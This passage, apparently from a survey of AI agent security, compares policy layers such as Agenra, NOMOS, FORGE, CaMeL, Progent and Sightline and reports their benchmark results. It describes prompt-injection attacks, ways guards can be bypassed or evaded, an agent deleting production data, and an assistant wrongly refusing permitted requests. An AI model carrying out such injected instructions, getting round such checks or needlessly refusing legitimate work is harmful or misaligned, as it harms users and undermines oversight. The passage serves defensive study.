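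The narrower tokens that Abdelwahab lists would have given only limited protection, because they restrict which projects a token can reach but not which operations it allows. A token for managing production domains could therefore probably still have deleted production data. Crane asked for limits on operations as well.

Every route to the deletion ended at Railway's own servers, whether it started in the dashboard, in an approved tool or with a stray token. A control there works regardless of the route, for much the same reason that output encoding belongs close to the sink. Railway's dashboard already delayed deletions by 48 hours, but its API did not. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee explained this difference to another customer, who had lost a volume on April 13. Railway announced on May 1, in *Undoable volume deletes* (2026), that API deletions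 now have the same delay. The delay doesn't make mediation more complete, but a deletion that bypasses mediation can now be undone within 48 hours.

### What Agenra proves

The second and third premises concern the facts and the check itself. In *Agenra*, Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026) built a policy layer with unusually strong evidence that its core is correct. They wrote the core in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Ordinary Python code passes requests to the core and runs the tools.

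In the main example, an agent has to look up Alice's address and send her the public parts of a private report once. The policy requires the message body to come from an approved function that removes private fields. The recipient must match the address in a designated directory, and the agent may attempt only one send.

The agent refers to stored results by handles, which are identifiers the software uses to look up the actual values. This prevents the agent from submitting the private report while describing it as the public summary. When the agent proposes the send, the core checks where the body came from, how confidential it is, who the recipient is and whether any sends remain. It then deducts one send before the mail tool runs. A failed send still counts, because the message may have gone out even if the tool reported an error.

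The proofs cover several of these steps. For instance, they show that the core admits a send only if the recorded history of the body leads back to the approved function, never exceeds the limit on a permission, and uses up a one-time approval before the tool runs. These results hold for anything the model proposes, including a call that an attacker designed.

The proofs do not cover the Python code around the core, which must translate the policy correctly and then run exactly the call that the core approved. If that code checked one recipient and mailed another, the message would go to the wrong person even though every proof was still valid. The proofs also assume that calls are handled one at a time. If two sends were handled at once under a policy that permits only one, both could be approved because the permitted send would still be recorded as unused when each was checked.

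Tools must also do only what their descriptions declare. In one experiment, Shivakumar and colleagues registered a batch tool with fewer effects than it had, and the core allowed an undeclared deletion. Complete mediation can also fail inside the agent's own software. Some agent frameworks call outside code before running a tool, but the check does not block the action if the framework only logs a refusal and runs the tool anyway.

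#### A wrong address from a trusted directory

Agenra fills in Alice's address from the designated field of the designated lookup. The core accepts no other source, so a planted email claiming that Alice has moved can't change the address.

But if an attacker has edited the directory, the lookup returns the attacker's address, the core stores it as Alice's, and the send passes every check. The core can't detect the error because it has no second record to compare. If a later lookup returned a different address, the core would detect the conflict and reject both addresses for the rest of the task. There is no conflict if the attacker changes the directory before the first lookup and doesn't change it again.

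"Trusted" here describes a value's source, not its accuracy. A trusted search tool can work correctly and still return a document containing hostile instructions. Similarly, if the shop's software looks up an order's owner before a refund, a wrong entry in the order database still sends the money to the wrong customer.

#### Keeping the agent away from the rules

An Agenra agent may request tool calls but may not edit the policy, register values or issue approvals. Agenra enforces these limits inside a single Python process, and Shivakumar and colleagues note that it doesn't isolate arbitrary Python code. This hardly matters for an agent that can only look up addresses and send email, but an agent that can run its own code in the same process might get past the limits.

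Palumbo and colleagues' guarantee doesn't apply if a policy allows actions that can modify the policy or the monitor's process. This condition is reasonable but difficult to meet with coding agents, which normally edit files and run programs. The policy and the monitor have to be somewhere those programs can't write to. A gateway on a separate server, such as AgentCore's, meets this condition more easily than a check inside the agent's own program.

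Shivakumar and colleagues also tested Agenra against live attacks. With no guard, an agent running the open model Qwen sent the raw report in 15 of 20 attacked runs, and one running Hermes sent it in 1 of 20. Agenra reduced both counts to zero. A simpler guard that the researchers wrote by hand did the same, so the trials are stronger evidence for checking calls in general than for the proofs. In GitHub tasks with three configurations of newer Claude models, no attack succeeded even without a guard, so those tasks could not show whether Agenra helps.

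### Turning written policy into rules

Most companies already have policies, but they are written in prose, so someone has to turn a sentence such as "basic economy flights cannot be modified" into a rule about particular tools and arguments. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, had a language model do this and counted the errors.

NOMOS works in four steps, and only the second uses a model:

1. Software splits the policy document into clauses.
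2. The model matches each clause to a condition from a fixed list and names the tools it should govern. It does this five times, and NOMOS later discards rules that don't appear in a majority of the runs.
3. Software compares each candidate rule with the list of available tools and their arguments, then repairs or rejects rules that can't work.
4. Software writes out the surviving rules, each with the sentence it came from.

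People prepare the list of conditions beforehand. For the airline sentence, the model picks the condition "the cabin is basic economy" and the tool that changes a reservation's flights. The third step checks that the rule can work by confirming that the tool exists and takes a reservation number, which the condition needs. It doesn't check that the rule has the right meaning, and Yu and colleagues found that the rule applies more broadly than the sentence does.

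While the agent is running, the gate uses facts only from tool results and the user's own messages. If a hidden instruction leads the model to output a claim that the user approved a transfer, the gate still has no record of an approval.

The model proposed 79 candidate rules for an airline's policy and 53 for a retailer's. Many had structural defects:

| Defect | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
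| The rule blocks the tool needed to satisfy it | 0 | 4 |
| It requires confirmation for merely looking something up | 5 | 0 |
| It depends on an argument that the tool doesn't take | 8 | 1 |
| Nothing in the system could ever satisfy it | 5 | 0 |
| It covers every tool and can't be narrowed | 11 | 2 |
| Total | 29 (36.7%) | 7 (13.2%) |

In the first defect, the model mistranslated the retailer's requirement that the agent authenticate the customer at the start of a conversation. The resulting rule blocked every tool until authentication was complete, including the two tools that perform authentication, so the agent could never have helped any customer. NOMOS repaired the rule by exempting those two tools. After repairs, rejections and the merging of duplicates, 10 airline rules and 5 retail rules remained.

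Using a larger model does not fully solve the problem. When Yu and colleagues used a frontier model for the second step, six of its 91 candidates depended on arguments that the tools lacked, and one of its finished rules would have permanently blocked all 14 airline tools.

Other mistakes produce rules that are structurally valid but wrong. A telecom policy told staff to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment. The model produced a rule that forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue, the only time they should be sent. Yu and colleagues caught this by replaying old conversations in which an agent without the gate had completed its task. The rule would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests in them. This method needs records of successful work, and it can find rules that block too much but not rules that permit too much.

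#### Results on customer service tasks

Yu and colleagues tested the gate on τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service under written policies. They scored violations with a separate set of rules they wrote by hand. The agent ran on gemma-4-26B, a fairly small open model, so the rates without the gate are weak evidence about the strongest current models.

| Domain | Violations without the gate | Violations with the gate |
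|---|---|---|
| Airline | 234 of 353 changes (66.3%) | 3 of 116 (2.6%) |
| Retail | 188 of 611 changes (30.8%) | 40 of 582 (6.9%) |

The violation rates without the gate depend heavily on how one reads the confirmation rule. If a customer's single "yes" can cover a whole batch of changes, the rates without the gate fall to 36.8% and 13.6%. On that reading, the gate still reduces them, to 2.6% and 5.3%.

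With the gate, the share of airline runs that completed the task without a violation rose from 32.4% to 47.6%, even though the agent made only a third as many changes, so it was not just breaking fewer rules by doing less. In retail the share rose from 41.0% to 47.8%, but nearly all of that gain disappears if one "yes" can cover a batch of changes.

A gate that accurately enforces an imperfect policy can still allow wrong actions and block legitimate ones, as a banking test showed. The policy allowed payments only to people the user had named or had dealt with before. Prompt-injection attacks from the AgentDojo benchmark succeeded 46.5% of the time without the gate, and none of 288 succeeded with it. In eight cases, however, the agent diverted a payment to somebody the user had paid before, which the policy permits. The gate also refused to pay a genuine bill because the account number appeared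 only in the bill.

### Rules that nobody wrote

Of the 40 retail violations that got past the gate, 21 were of two clauses missing from the compiled rules. One restricts where a refund may go, and the other forbids exchanging an item for an identical one. The hand-written scoring rules also covered both clauses incompletely. Yu and colleagues discovered this only when they audited the scoring with a second model and checked the disagreements against the transcripts. Correcting the scoring raised the measured retail violation rate with the gate from 3.3% to 6.9%.

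The gate couldn't have recovered the missing clauses at runtime, because it has only a request, some facts and a list of rules. If no rule specifies where a refund may go, the gate would handle a refund to the wrong card the same way as a refund to the right one. The first is wrong because it goes against the company's intention, and the gate has no record of that intention beyond the rules.

Cedar denies any action that no policy permits, which blocks tools the policy writers overlooked but doesn't catch conditions they left out. If the shop forgets to include its 90-day limit in the policy, a 300-dollar refund on a four-month-old order goes through.

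Agenra's first policy for the report task allowed one send of public content to Alice but didn't require the content to come from the approved function. When the designers replayed calls from their agent trials, the policy allowed five with a different body. They added a rule about the body's origin, which rejected all five and still allowed every legitimate order of steps. But an agent could satisfy that rule by running the approved function on an attacker's text instead of the report, and closing that gap took another rule. Someone had to find each gap by comparing the policy with the task.

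A correct policy can also become wrong when somebody edits it, even if the edit only broadens a permission. Suppose the first permission on a list lets an agent delete file B once, the second lets it delete file A once, and the software uses the first permission that fits each action. An administrator then extends the first permission to cover either file. If the agent now deletes A, it uses up the first permission and can no longer delete B, which the original policy allowed. It can also delete A a second time, which the original policy forbade.

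Agenra can check edits for this problem before anyone installs them. In a test with 51 edits, it approved all 21 that kept every declared task working and none of the 30 that broke one. The researchers wrote the edits, so the result doesn't show how often the check would approve harmless edits in practice. An edit can also keep every task working and still be unsafe. For example, raising Alice's limit from one message to two passes the check but permits a second message that the original policy was meant to prevent.

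### Whether the conditions make the guarantee empty

The guarantee is useful even though it depends on four premises, because the premises are about things people can inspect. Before April 24, someone at PocketOS could have searched the company's files for tokens and tested what each one could do, whereas nobody could have listed what Claude Opus 4.6 would do after every possible credential mismatch. NOMOS found the authentication deadlock by comparing lists of tool names, which takes milliseconds and gives the same answer each time.

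If one premise fails, the rest of the guarantee may still hold. If an attacker has altered Alice's directory entry, the message goes to the attacker, but it still contains only what the approved function released, and the agent can send only one message. A system that relies on the model to resist manipulation has no such limits once that resistance fails.

The reply is weaker for some premises than for others. Software can show that a rule will never work, but not that one is missing, so the fourth premise always depends on somebody's judgement. The first premise depends on the agent. If an agent can call only six registered tools, an engineer can list every route it has to the outside world. A coding agent with a shell, a network connection and a developer's files can use whatever routes exist on that machine, so an engineer should probably assume that the first premise is false for it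 until someone has checked.

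## Policies that take account of where data came from

Suppose an agent proposes to email someone outside the company. The company probably doesn't mind if the body summarizes a public brochure, but the email is a leak if it summarizes confidential merger plans. Both proposals use the same tool and may have the same recipient, so a rule that checks only the call has to allow both or block both, unless it can detect a secret from its wording.

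The two emails differ in what the agent read before writing them. Provenance is the record of which earlier messages and data may have influenced an output or action. Agenra used provenance when it required the body of Alice's email to come from an approved function. FORGE, built by Palumbo and colleagues, keeps this record for a whole system of agents and lets policy writers refer to it in their rules.

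### How FORGE records influence

FORGE treats an agent's run as a set of events, each of which is a message, a tool call or a tool result. Events that have an outside effect or are security-sensitive also count as actions, and FORGE holds each action until it has a verdict.

A relation called happens-before links the events. One event happens before another if it came earlier and may have influenced it, which FORGE decides as follows:

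- If one agent, user or tool produces two events, the earlier happens before the later.
- If an agent receives a message and then produces an event, the message happens before the event.
- A tool call happens before its result, and the result happens before any event that uses it.

The relation is also transitive, so if A happens before B and B before C, then A happens before C. Two events are concurrent if neither happens before the other. If two agents work in parallel and never exchange anything, a secret that one reads doesn't count against the other's email, even if the read appears first in the log.

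FORGE stores these links as a graph, with an arrow from each event to the later events that may depend on it. When a model generates a reply, FORGE draws an arrow to it from every message in the model's input, because FORGE can't determine which messages the model used. Some of these arrows may be unnecessary and lead FORGE to block a harmless action, but omitting an arrow can hide a real influence.

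Policy writers express their rules in Datalog, a logic language originally developed for querying databases. Each rule states that one fact follows from others. In slightly simplified form, two rules define which events are untrusted:

`Untrusted(x) :- OutsideInput(x).`

`Untrusted(x) :- DependsOn(x, y), Untrusted(y).`

The first rule makes anything that came from outside untrusted. The second makes an event untrusted if it depends on another untrusted event. Because the second rule refers to itself, the label travels through any number of steps. A matching pair of rules defines which events carry secrets, and a final rule uses both labels:

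`Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Untrusted(a), Secret(a).`

The commas mean "and", so this rule denies an action only if it sends something outside and depends on both untrusted input and a secret. Cedar evaluates each request separately, so another program would have to trace these dependencies and give Cedar the result. Datalog rules can also test for something missing, such as an approval that should be among the events leading to an action.

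When an agent proposes an action, FORGE reaches a verdict in four steps:

1. It identifies the message that led to the action and waits until the graph contains everything that led to that message.
2. It collects facts about the action and its arguments, the verified identity of the requester, and the earlier events in the graph.
3. It applies all the rules to these facts.
4. It blocks the action if the rules produce a denial. If they produce only a permission, it allows the action. If they produce neither, it applies a default that the company has chosen.

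Unlike Cedar, FORGE can allow requests that no rule matches, which suits a company that only wants to stop a few known kinds of harm.

The wait in the first step matters because FORGE would miss an email's link to a secret file if it checked the email before recording that the agent had opened the file. The wait can still fail if a single function starts several tasks at once and FORGE hasn't yet recorded the messages they produce.

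### From a vendor's document to a blocked email

Palumbo and colleagues work through a run in which a user asks for a summary of an outside vendor's document. The document contains a hidden instruction to send internal data to an outside address. The last two columns follow from the rules above:

| Event | What happens | Untrusted? | Secret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A system message configures the agent | No | No |
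| 1 | The user asks for the summary | No | No |
| 2 | The agent calls a tool to read the vendor's document | No | No |
| 3 | The tool returns the document | Yes, it came from outside | No |
| 4 | The agent calls the tool to read a confidential internal file | Yes, through event 3 | No |
| 5 | The tool returns the internal file | Yes, through event 4 | Yes, the file is confidential |
| 6 | The agent proposes an email to an outside recipient | Yes | Yes |

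Event 6 meets all three conditions, so FORGE blocks the email and returns the reason to the agent. FORGE doesn't need to find the hidden instruction or determine whether the model followed it.

Nobody tampered with the internal file, but it gets the untrusted label because the vendor's document may have caused the agent to open it. That is sensible here, though it also shows how quickly a label can spread beyond the text that first carried it.

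The rule applies only when the email is both untrusted and secret. The email wouldn't be secret if the agent had never opened the internal file. If the agent had skipped the vendor's document and sent the confidential file outside by mistake, the rule wouldn't apply because the email would be secret but not untrusted. The rule stops leaks that an outsider may have caused, so a company that also worries about the model's own mistakes needs a stricter one.

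### FORGE in trials

Palumbo and colleagues tested this rule on an agent running GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, that had access to classified files and an email tool. In one scenario, a document contained hidden instructions to send top-secret merger plans to an outsider. In the other, the agent had to email a summary of a quarterly report to a colleague. With only a prompt instruction not to leak data, the agent sent the merger plans in all five trials. With FORGE, it tried to send them six times across five trials, and FORGE blocked every attempt. The agent also completed the ordinary task in all five trials.

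The rule always blocks an email once both labels reach it, so the five trials are better read as a check that FORGE recorded the labels correctly in this setup than as an estimate of the leak rate. Five trials with one attack text is a very small sample for such an estimate. If leaks happened at random, zero leaks in five trials would be compatible with a true rate as high as 45%.

Provenance rules can also enforce the order of actions. In a five-agent system that answers questions about drug safety, an agent needs a supervisor's approval in each new session before it queries the US Food and Drug Administration's drug-label database. In 15 trials without FORGE, agents running GPT-4.1 made 40 unapproved queries. They made none with FORGE, and all 15 answers were correct in both conditions.

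Another policy lets a coding agent publish code only if a security scan has passed after every edit. A scan run before an edit doesn't count, because the edit isn't among the events that led to the scan. In one example, the agent wrote a search feature with an SQL injection flaw, and FORGE blocked it from publishing the code. The agent then ran the scan, which found the flaw, and rewrote the query with parameters.

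A much larger test than these used τ²-bench, the customer service benchmark on which Yu and colleagues tested NOMOS. Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview each attempted 50 airline tasks and 114 retail tasks four times, with and without FORGE:

| Tasks completed | Without FORGE | With FORGE |
|---|---|---|
| Airline, Claude | 78.5% | 86.0% |
| Airline, GPT | 63.0% | 77.5% |
| Airline, Gemini | 82.5% | 81.0% |
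| Airline, average | 74.7% | 81.5% |
| Retail, average | 86.3% | 87.4% |

Blocking actions helps an agent finish its work in this benchmark because breaking a rule often means failing the task. For example, an agent might book a checked bag that the customer never requested. FORGE blocks the booking and returns the reason to the agent, which can then make the correct booking.

The results fit this explanation. FORGE blocked at least one action in 33 of the 150 combinations of airline task and model, and the success rate in those combinations rose from 38.6% to 69.7%. In the other 117, it stayed at 84.8%. Gemini's small decline was three runs out of 200 and could easily be chance. The researchers wrote the rules for this benchmark's policies, so a company should probably not expect the same gain from its first attempt at a policy.

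The check itself is fast, with a median delay of 0.72 milliseconds, measured from the agent's side, when 32 agents were running at once. Most of the added time comes from refusals, because the agent then has to call the model again to find another approach. In the five-trial test, the average scenario took 5.3 seconds without FORGE and 11.1 seconds with the rule that combines both labels.

### Security against completed tasks

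On AgentDojo, the prompt-injection benchmark, FORGE made the agent much safer but less useful. Palumbo and colleagues used an agent running GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and repeated the whole benchmark five times. Each repetition had 97 ordinary tasks and 949 runs under attack. In every row below, the software also repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results, which is a defense by prompting:

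| Added protection | Ordinary tasks completed | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 72.5% | 14.1% |
| Tool filter | 73.4% | 69.5% | 3.1% |
| FORGE with the FIDES policy | 33.2% | 34.4% | 0.6% |
| FORGE with its own provenance policy | 62.5% | 63.8% | 0.9% |

FORGE's provenance policy reduced successful attacks from 14.1% to 0.9%. The 0.9% includes some attempts that FORGE blocked but the benchmark still counted as successes. Without those, the rate is 0.2%, or 10 of 4,745 runs. In all ten, the agent's final answer recommended the attacker's hotel. FORGE didn't check that answer because it wasn't an action.

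With FORGE's policy, the agent failed to complete about a quarter of the ordinary tasks it would otherwise have completed. The tool filter, which uses a model to identify the tools the user's request needs and bans the rest, lost fewer. Out of every hundred attacks, FORGE's policy stops roughly two more than the filter, but it loses about eleven more of every hundred ordinary tasks. That could be worthwhile for bank transfers but not for restaurant bookings. The filter also can't stop an attack that needs only the tools the user's task needs. Newer models may resist more of these attacks on their own, as the newer Claude models did in Agenra's GitHub tasks, which would leave fewer for FORGE's policy to prevent.

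The third row uses a policy from FIDES, a system described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025). The policy forbids consequential actions once the agent's context contains untrusted content, so reading one web page can block all later ones. The 33.2% is not a fair score for FIDES as a whole, because Palumbo and colleagues applied the policy to AgentDojo's standard agent, which lacks FIDES's planner. That planner hides selected tool results from the model so that they don't affect its context, and FIDES's designers report only "a modest loss in utility".

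Fewer tasks fail under FORGE's own policy because it checks each argument. An agent that has read untrusted text may still send an email if the recipient's address appears in the user's request or the operator's records. A deletion is allowed only if the user asked for one and identified the target.

When a user identifies a target only by description, such as "delete the largest file", FORGE works out from the file listing which file is the largest and compares it with the agent's choice. After deleting the correct file, an agent could list the files again, and the second-largest file would then match the description. To prevent this, FORGE refuses the deletion if any listing in the run points to a different file.

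In a travel task, a user wanted a hotel below a certain price and an attacker wanted the most expensive hotel for the same dates. The policy had no rule about prices, so it still allowed three of the attacker's bookings in the runs without the repeated request.

### CaMeL and Progent

FORGE lets a model read untrusted text and then restricts what it can do. CaMeL, published by Debenedetti and colleagues in 2025, instead keeps untrusted text away from the model that makes the plan. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which presents a successor design, explains how CaMeL divides the work. A privileged model receives only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program in restricted Python. A quarantined model reads the untrusted content and extracts values from it, but can't call tools. An interpreter runs the plan and passes these values between steps.

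For the vendor's document, the plan would be to read it, have the quarantined model summarize it, and email the summary to the user. The hidden instruction might distort the summary, but it can't add a step that opens the confidential file, because the plan is already fixed.

An attacker can still change the data within a correct plan. If a step takes a recipient's address from an email, the quarantined model might return the attacker's address. CaMeL therefore records each value's sources and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these records against a policy, which can block an address that came from an untrusted email.

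*ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) reports that CaMeL solves 77% of AgentDojo's tasks. That figure isn't directly comparable with FORGE's 62.5%, because CaMeL replaces the agent's whole way of working, while FORGE adds a check to an existing agent. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) compared CaMeL with the newer ELBA on AgentDojo's Slack tasks. Both systems resisted all 105 attacks, even with their policies turned off. Separating the planner from untrusted text seems to have been enough to stop the attacks on these tasks.

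CaMeL's records of where data came from can be incomplete. For example, a plan might set a variable to "no" and change it to "yes" if a document contains the word "urgent". If the word is absent, the variable may keep its trusted label, even though its value still depends on what the document contains. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to several agents, acknowledges that its interpreter inherits this fault. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) adds that CaMeL's labels are lost once a value enters a model's conversation, for example in a summary.

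Later work tries to make this tracking stricter and more widely usable. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) models CaMeL in a small formal language and proves that, in this language, changes to untrusted data can't alter any value labelled trusted. *SPA* (2026) keeps labels from one user query to the next. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer. A fixed plan is much harder to write for these agents because the privileged model has to anticipate what might be on the screen. Its plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for CaMeL's plans on AgentDojo.

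*Progent* (2025) limits the arguments of tool calls but doesn't track where data came from, so it could not apply the rule that blocked the email in FORGE's example. A model reads the user's request and sets limits for each relevant tool, and ordinary software enforces them. If the user asks to pay Acme, the payment tool might accept only Acme as a recipient. After a tool returns a result, the model decides whether to update the limits, which could let a planted instruction loosen them. Arunkumar and colleagues write that Progent prevents an attack from silently widening the permitted actions and reports a large reduction in successful attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark.

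Like Agenra, these designs can't verify that a value from an approved source is true. Arunkumar and colleagues built ConfGuard to catch some false values in machine maintenance, such as a report that a healthy machine has only three cycles of life left. It checks the number against the physical rule that a machine's remaining life can't increase and falls by at most one cycle per cycle of use.

### The cost of caution

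FORGE assumes that every message in a model's input may have influenced its reply. This is safe, but it leads to what researchers call label creep. Once an agent reads a secret, everything it writes afterwards carries the secret label, and so does the later output of any agent it then messages.

Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated label creep to find out how much a better arrangement of agents could reduce it. The simulation, which contained no language model, passed labels between agents as they worked through randomly generated tasks, mostly of 20 tool calls, and never removed a label. The researchers counted the share of calls that introduced or carried the sensitive label.

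The arrangement of the agents made some difference. With five agents and four sensitive calls per task, routing messages through a central coordinator raised the share of labelled calls by about five percentage points, compared with letting agents send each other only what the task required. Giving the sensitive tools to a few particular agents also helped. Adding more agents reduced the spread, but in the best-connected networks the number of connections to monitor grew with the square of the number of agents.

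Even the ideal arrangement didn't prevent the loss, and Gregory and colleagues conclude that systems also need a way to remove labels. Their measure counts labelled calls rather than failed tasks, so it doesn't show how much work a company would lose. The FIDES row in the AgentDojo results suggests that the loss can be very large when a policy blocks every labelled consequential action.

Some labels must be removed for an agent to do its job. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) notes that agents may legitimately need to follow outside documentation or release selected sensitive information, and argues that a policy must authorize every such relaxation. FORGE's exemption for addresses in the user's request is one such relaxation, and it relies on comparing exact values. The alternative is to estimate which inputs the model used and remove the labels that came from the others.

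### Estimating which inputs reach the output

Developers usually write a prompt as a template with placeholders, which the software fills with values such as a customer's message, a retrieved document or a setting. A model may copy one value into its output, use another to choose between "yes" and "no", and ignore a third. In *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary*, Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) present PRISM, a method that classifies how the model used each value, if at all.

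PRISM has 25 labels, ranging from word-for-word copying, through summaries and single decisions, to no visible effect. Three language models read the prompt and the output, choose labels independently and then discuss their disagreements. PRISM keeps a label if at least two of the models endorse it. It treats a value as having no influence only if all the value's labels are among these four: the model ignored the value, lacked the context to use it, lacked the ability to use it, or refused the request. In 8,119 cases from open-source Python programs, 7% of the values met this condition.

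The researchers then asked whether an attacker who controlled a value could affect a dangerous sink, such as a function that runs code. Human reviewers judged 353 combinations of value and sink and found a real path in 110 of them. A baseline that assumed every value reaches every sink found all 110, but only 31.2% of its warnings were correct. PRISM, using GPT-5.5 to trace the code after the model's output, found 93.6% of the real paths, and 72.5% of its warnings were correct. Its F1 score, which combines these two rates, was 81.7%, against 47.5% for the baseline.

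This improvement is the combined effect of both steps. PRISM's labels determine whether a value reaches the model's output, and GPT-5.5 determines whether that output reaches the sink. Since the labels rule out so few values, the second step probably accounts for much of the gain. A test of the second step alone would settle this, but the researchers don't report one.

A recall of 93.6% means that PRISM missed about seven real paths, although the paper's discussion of errors gives 17. Most of the misses arose in the second step, but some came from wrong labels. For example, the labelling models marked a system prompt as ignored when it had shaped the style of the output. PRISM also evaluates a value that a model inferred from the surrounding code. An attacker would supply a different value, and a model that ignores a harmless setting might follow an instruction in the same place.

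In *Sightline*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) look inside the model instead. As a language model generates each word, a mechanism called attention gives a weight to every earlier part of the text. The researchers give a computer-checked proof, written in Lean, that a small change in an input can affect a standard model's output only through attention to that input. But a model can attend to text without using it, so Sightline learns from labelled examples which patterns of attention indicate that the model used the text.

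A developer can choose what share of real influences Sightline may miss on average, such as 1%, and Sightline uses labelled examples to set its threshold to match. With the limit at 1%, it removed 43.9% to 65.6% of the unnecessary labels on programs it hadn't seen before, depending on the model. Its median time per model call was 0.12 to 0.20 seconds on the four models tested, all of them small and open, while asking a language model to judge a single value takes about 13 seconds. Outsiders can't see a closed model's attention, but an open model can process the same text in its place, and its accuracy was similar in the tests.

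The benefit is smaller than those percentages suggest, because only 12% to 14% of the values in these programs had no influence on the output. Out of 1,000 values, about 130 would carry unnecessary labels, and Sightline would remove roughly 57 to 85 of those labels. It would also remove the labels from about nine values that did influence the output.

Each of those nine is a possible security failure. If Sightline fails to detect that the vendor's document influenced an email, the email loses its untrusted label and FORGE's rule no longer blocks it. An unnecessary label only makes some extra work for the user.

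In a test with an agent running Qwen3-8B on AgentDojo, Sightline removed half of the unnecessary labels at a setting that allowed up to 5% misses. A policy like the one in FIDES still blocked all 34 calls that carried out an attack. This is encouraging, but with only 34 calls, the true failure rate could still be about 8%, and the attacks weren't designed to defeat Sightline.

An attacker who knows about Sightline is a harder problem, because the 1% limit is an average over calls that resemble the labelled examples. Arunkumar and colleagues, who use the same family of statistical methods in ConfGuard, point out that an attack breaks the assumption of resemblance, so the guarantee doesn't hold when there is one. Xu and colleagues also prove that an input can receive almost no attention and still determine the output. They found no such case among 11,746 real influences in one model, but nobody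 had written those inputs to evade detection.

Estimates like these seem reasonable for deciding whether an agent may draft a reply or add a calendar entry, where someone can easily undo a mistake. For a payment or an email that leaves the company, a developer should probably keep the unnecessary labels and accept that some work will be blocked.

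## Permitted actions that carry unsafe content

An action can pass every rule about who proposed it and what influenced it, and still do damage because one of its arguments is wrong or because the tool mishandles a perfectly good one. Suppose the shop lets its support assistant correct the name on an order. A customer writes that the name on order 12345 should be O'Brien, and the model proposes this call:

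`update_name(order=12346, name="O'Brien")`

The assistant has permission to use this tool, so a policy layer that checks only permission allows the call. But the order number is off by one and belongs to another customer. Suppose also that the tool builds its SQL by pasting the name between quotation marks, so the apostrophe breaks the query. A single "allow" can blur three questions:

| Question | Answer for this call | What a check needs to know |
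|---|---|---|
| May this caller use this tool? | Yes | Who the caller is, and the rules |
| Are the argument values acceptable? | No, the order is somebody else's | Who owns order 12346 |
| Will the receiving program interpret them safely? | No, the apostrophe ends the text early | How the tool builds its query |

The two faults need separate fixes. Even if the model gets the order number right, the query still fails. Parameterizing the query lets the call succeed, but if the order number is still wrong, the call puts O'Brien's name on a stranger's order, which is worse than an error message.

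Authorization concerns permission to use the tool, and validity concerns whether the values are right. The line between them depends on how detailed the rules are. For example, a rule that ties each order to its owner turns the wrong order number into an authorization failure.

### Read-only access to confidential reviews

The software consultancy Evil Martians found a gap of this kind in its own office software. *Access control for AI agents on Rails* (Platonov and Turner, 2026) describes Ocean, an assistant that answers employees' questions about staffing, projects and time off. The model writes an SQL query, a tool runs it on the company's database, and the model turns the result into an answer. The tool accepted any single `SELECT` statement, which reads data, and rejected statements that change or delete it.

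This was reasonable while most of the data was open to the whole company. Then peer reviews moved into the same system, and the chief executive asked whether Ocean could reveal them. Nobody was sure, so the developers tested it on demonstration data by asking for active reviews with their feedback and scores. Ocean returned both, along with the reviewers' names, which the developers hadn't asked for.

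The leak happened because the query ran with the application's database access instead of the employee's, which is another case of the confused deputy problem. Nobody had manipulated the model. The employee had permission to use Ocean, Ocean had permission to run queries, and the query changed no data.

The company already had rules about who may see which records, written in Action Policy, an authorization framework for Ruby on Rails applications. The application's ordinary screens applied these rules, but Ocean's SQL bypassed them by going straight to the database. Removing SQL would have closed the gap but made Ocean much less useful, because nobody can predict what employees will ask. The company's database, SQLite, has no per-user permissions, and software that added the missing conditions to each query would have been a fragile way to protect people's privacy. The developers also built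 a version that generated a lookup tool from each rule. It worked, but they deleted most of it because it was harder to audit than the rules themselves.

The existing policies were extended to declare which rows and columns Ocean may return. For peer reviews, the rows are the active reviews assigned to the employee who is asking. The columns include dates and the people involved but leave out scores and feedback. Rows and columns need separate rules because an employee may be allowed to know that a review exists but not to read it.

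Ocean now has two ways to query the database. The model can still write SQL for tables that every employee may read in full. Before a query runs, a parser lists every table in it, and if any has restricted rows or columns, the tool refuses the query and directs the model to a second tool. The second tool accepts only a record type, exact-match filters, a choice of columns, a sort order and a limit, and ordinary application code applies the policy. A table without a declaration is unavailable through either tool.

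When the developers repeated their test, Ocean returned two reviews with names and dates, and no scores or feedback reached the model. The defaults still leave a small gap because Ocean may return every column if a declaration has no column list, including a sensitive column that somebody adds later. The company has an automatic test for sensitive fields in explicit column lists, but it might not catch a declaration without a list.

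The fix also made Ocean too cautious. When someone asked for all the reviews in progress in the company, Ocean answered that it had no tool for this, although it could have listed the ones that person was allowed to see. The developers changed the prompt to explain that "all" means all the rows the employee is allowed to see. This was safe because the prompt no longer determined what Ocean could return.

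They now test the boundary separately from the model's behaviour. In one test, they put a secret value in a settings table and ask Ocean to print the table. Ordinary code marks the test as failed if the secret appears in the answer or if the model even tries to reach the table with raw SQL. A second model grades answer quality in a larger set of tests, but its grade can't override a failure caused by a leak.

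A permitted query can also cause trouble by running too long. Ocean's tool returns at most 500 rows, but its developers had disabled a five-second time limit while they waited for a fix to a database library. Platonov and Turner accept this for an internal tool but warn that a customer-facing one must have the limit.

### TicketOracle's URL tool

Ocean's query tool blocked changes to the database, but some other tools are read-only merely by convention. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026), in *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, built a deliberately vulnerable concert-ticket site called TicketOracle to test what an outsider could do through such a tool.

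TicketOracle's assistant has one tool, which fetches the page at a given web address and returns its contents. Developers would expect the model to supply the address of a concert's page. But the request comes from the site's own server, which can also reach an administration service that outsiders can't. An attack that makes a server send requests to a service like this is called server-side request forgery.

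The tool sends only GET requests, which by convention read a page without changing anything. In TicketOracle's administration service, however, a GET request to the right address deletes a user. A rule that permitted only "read" requests would have allowed the deletion.

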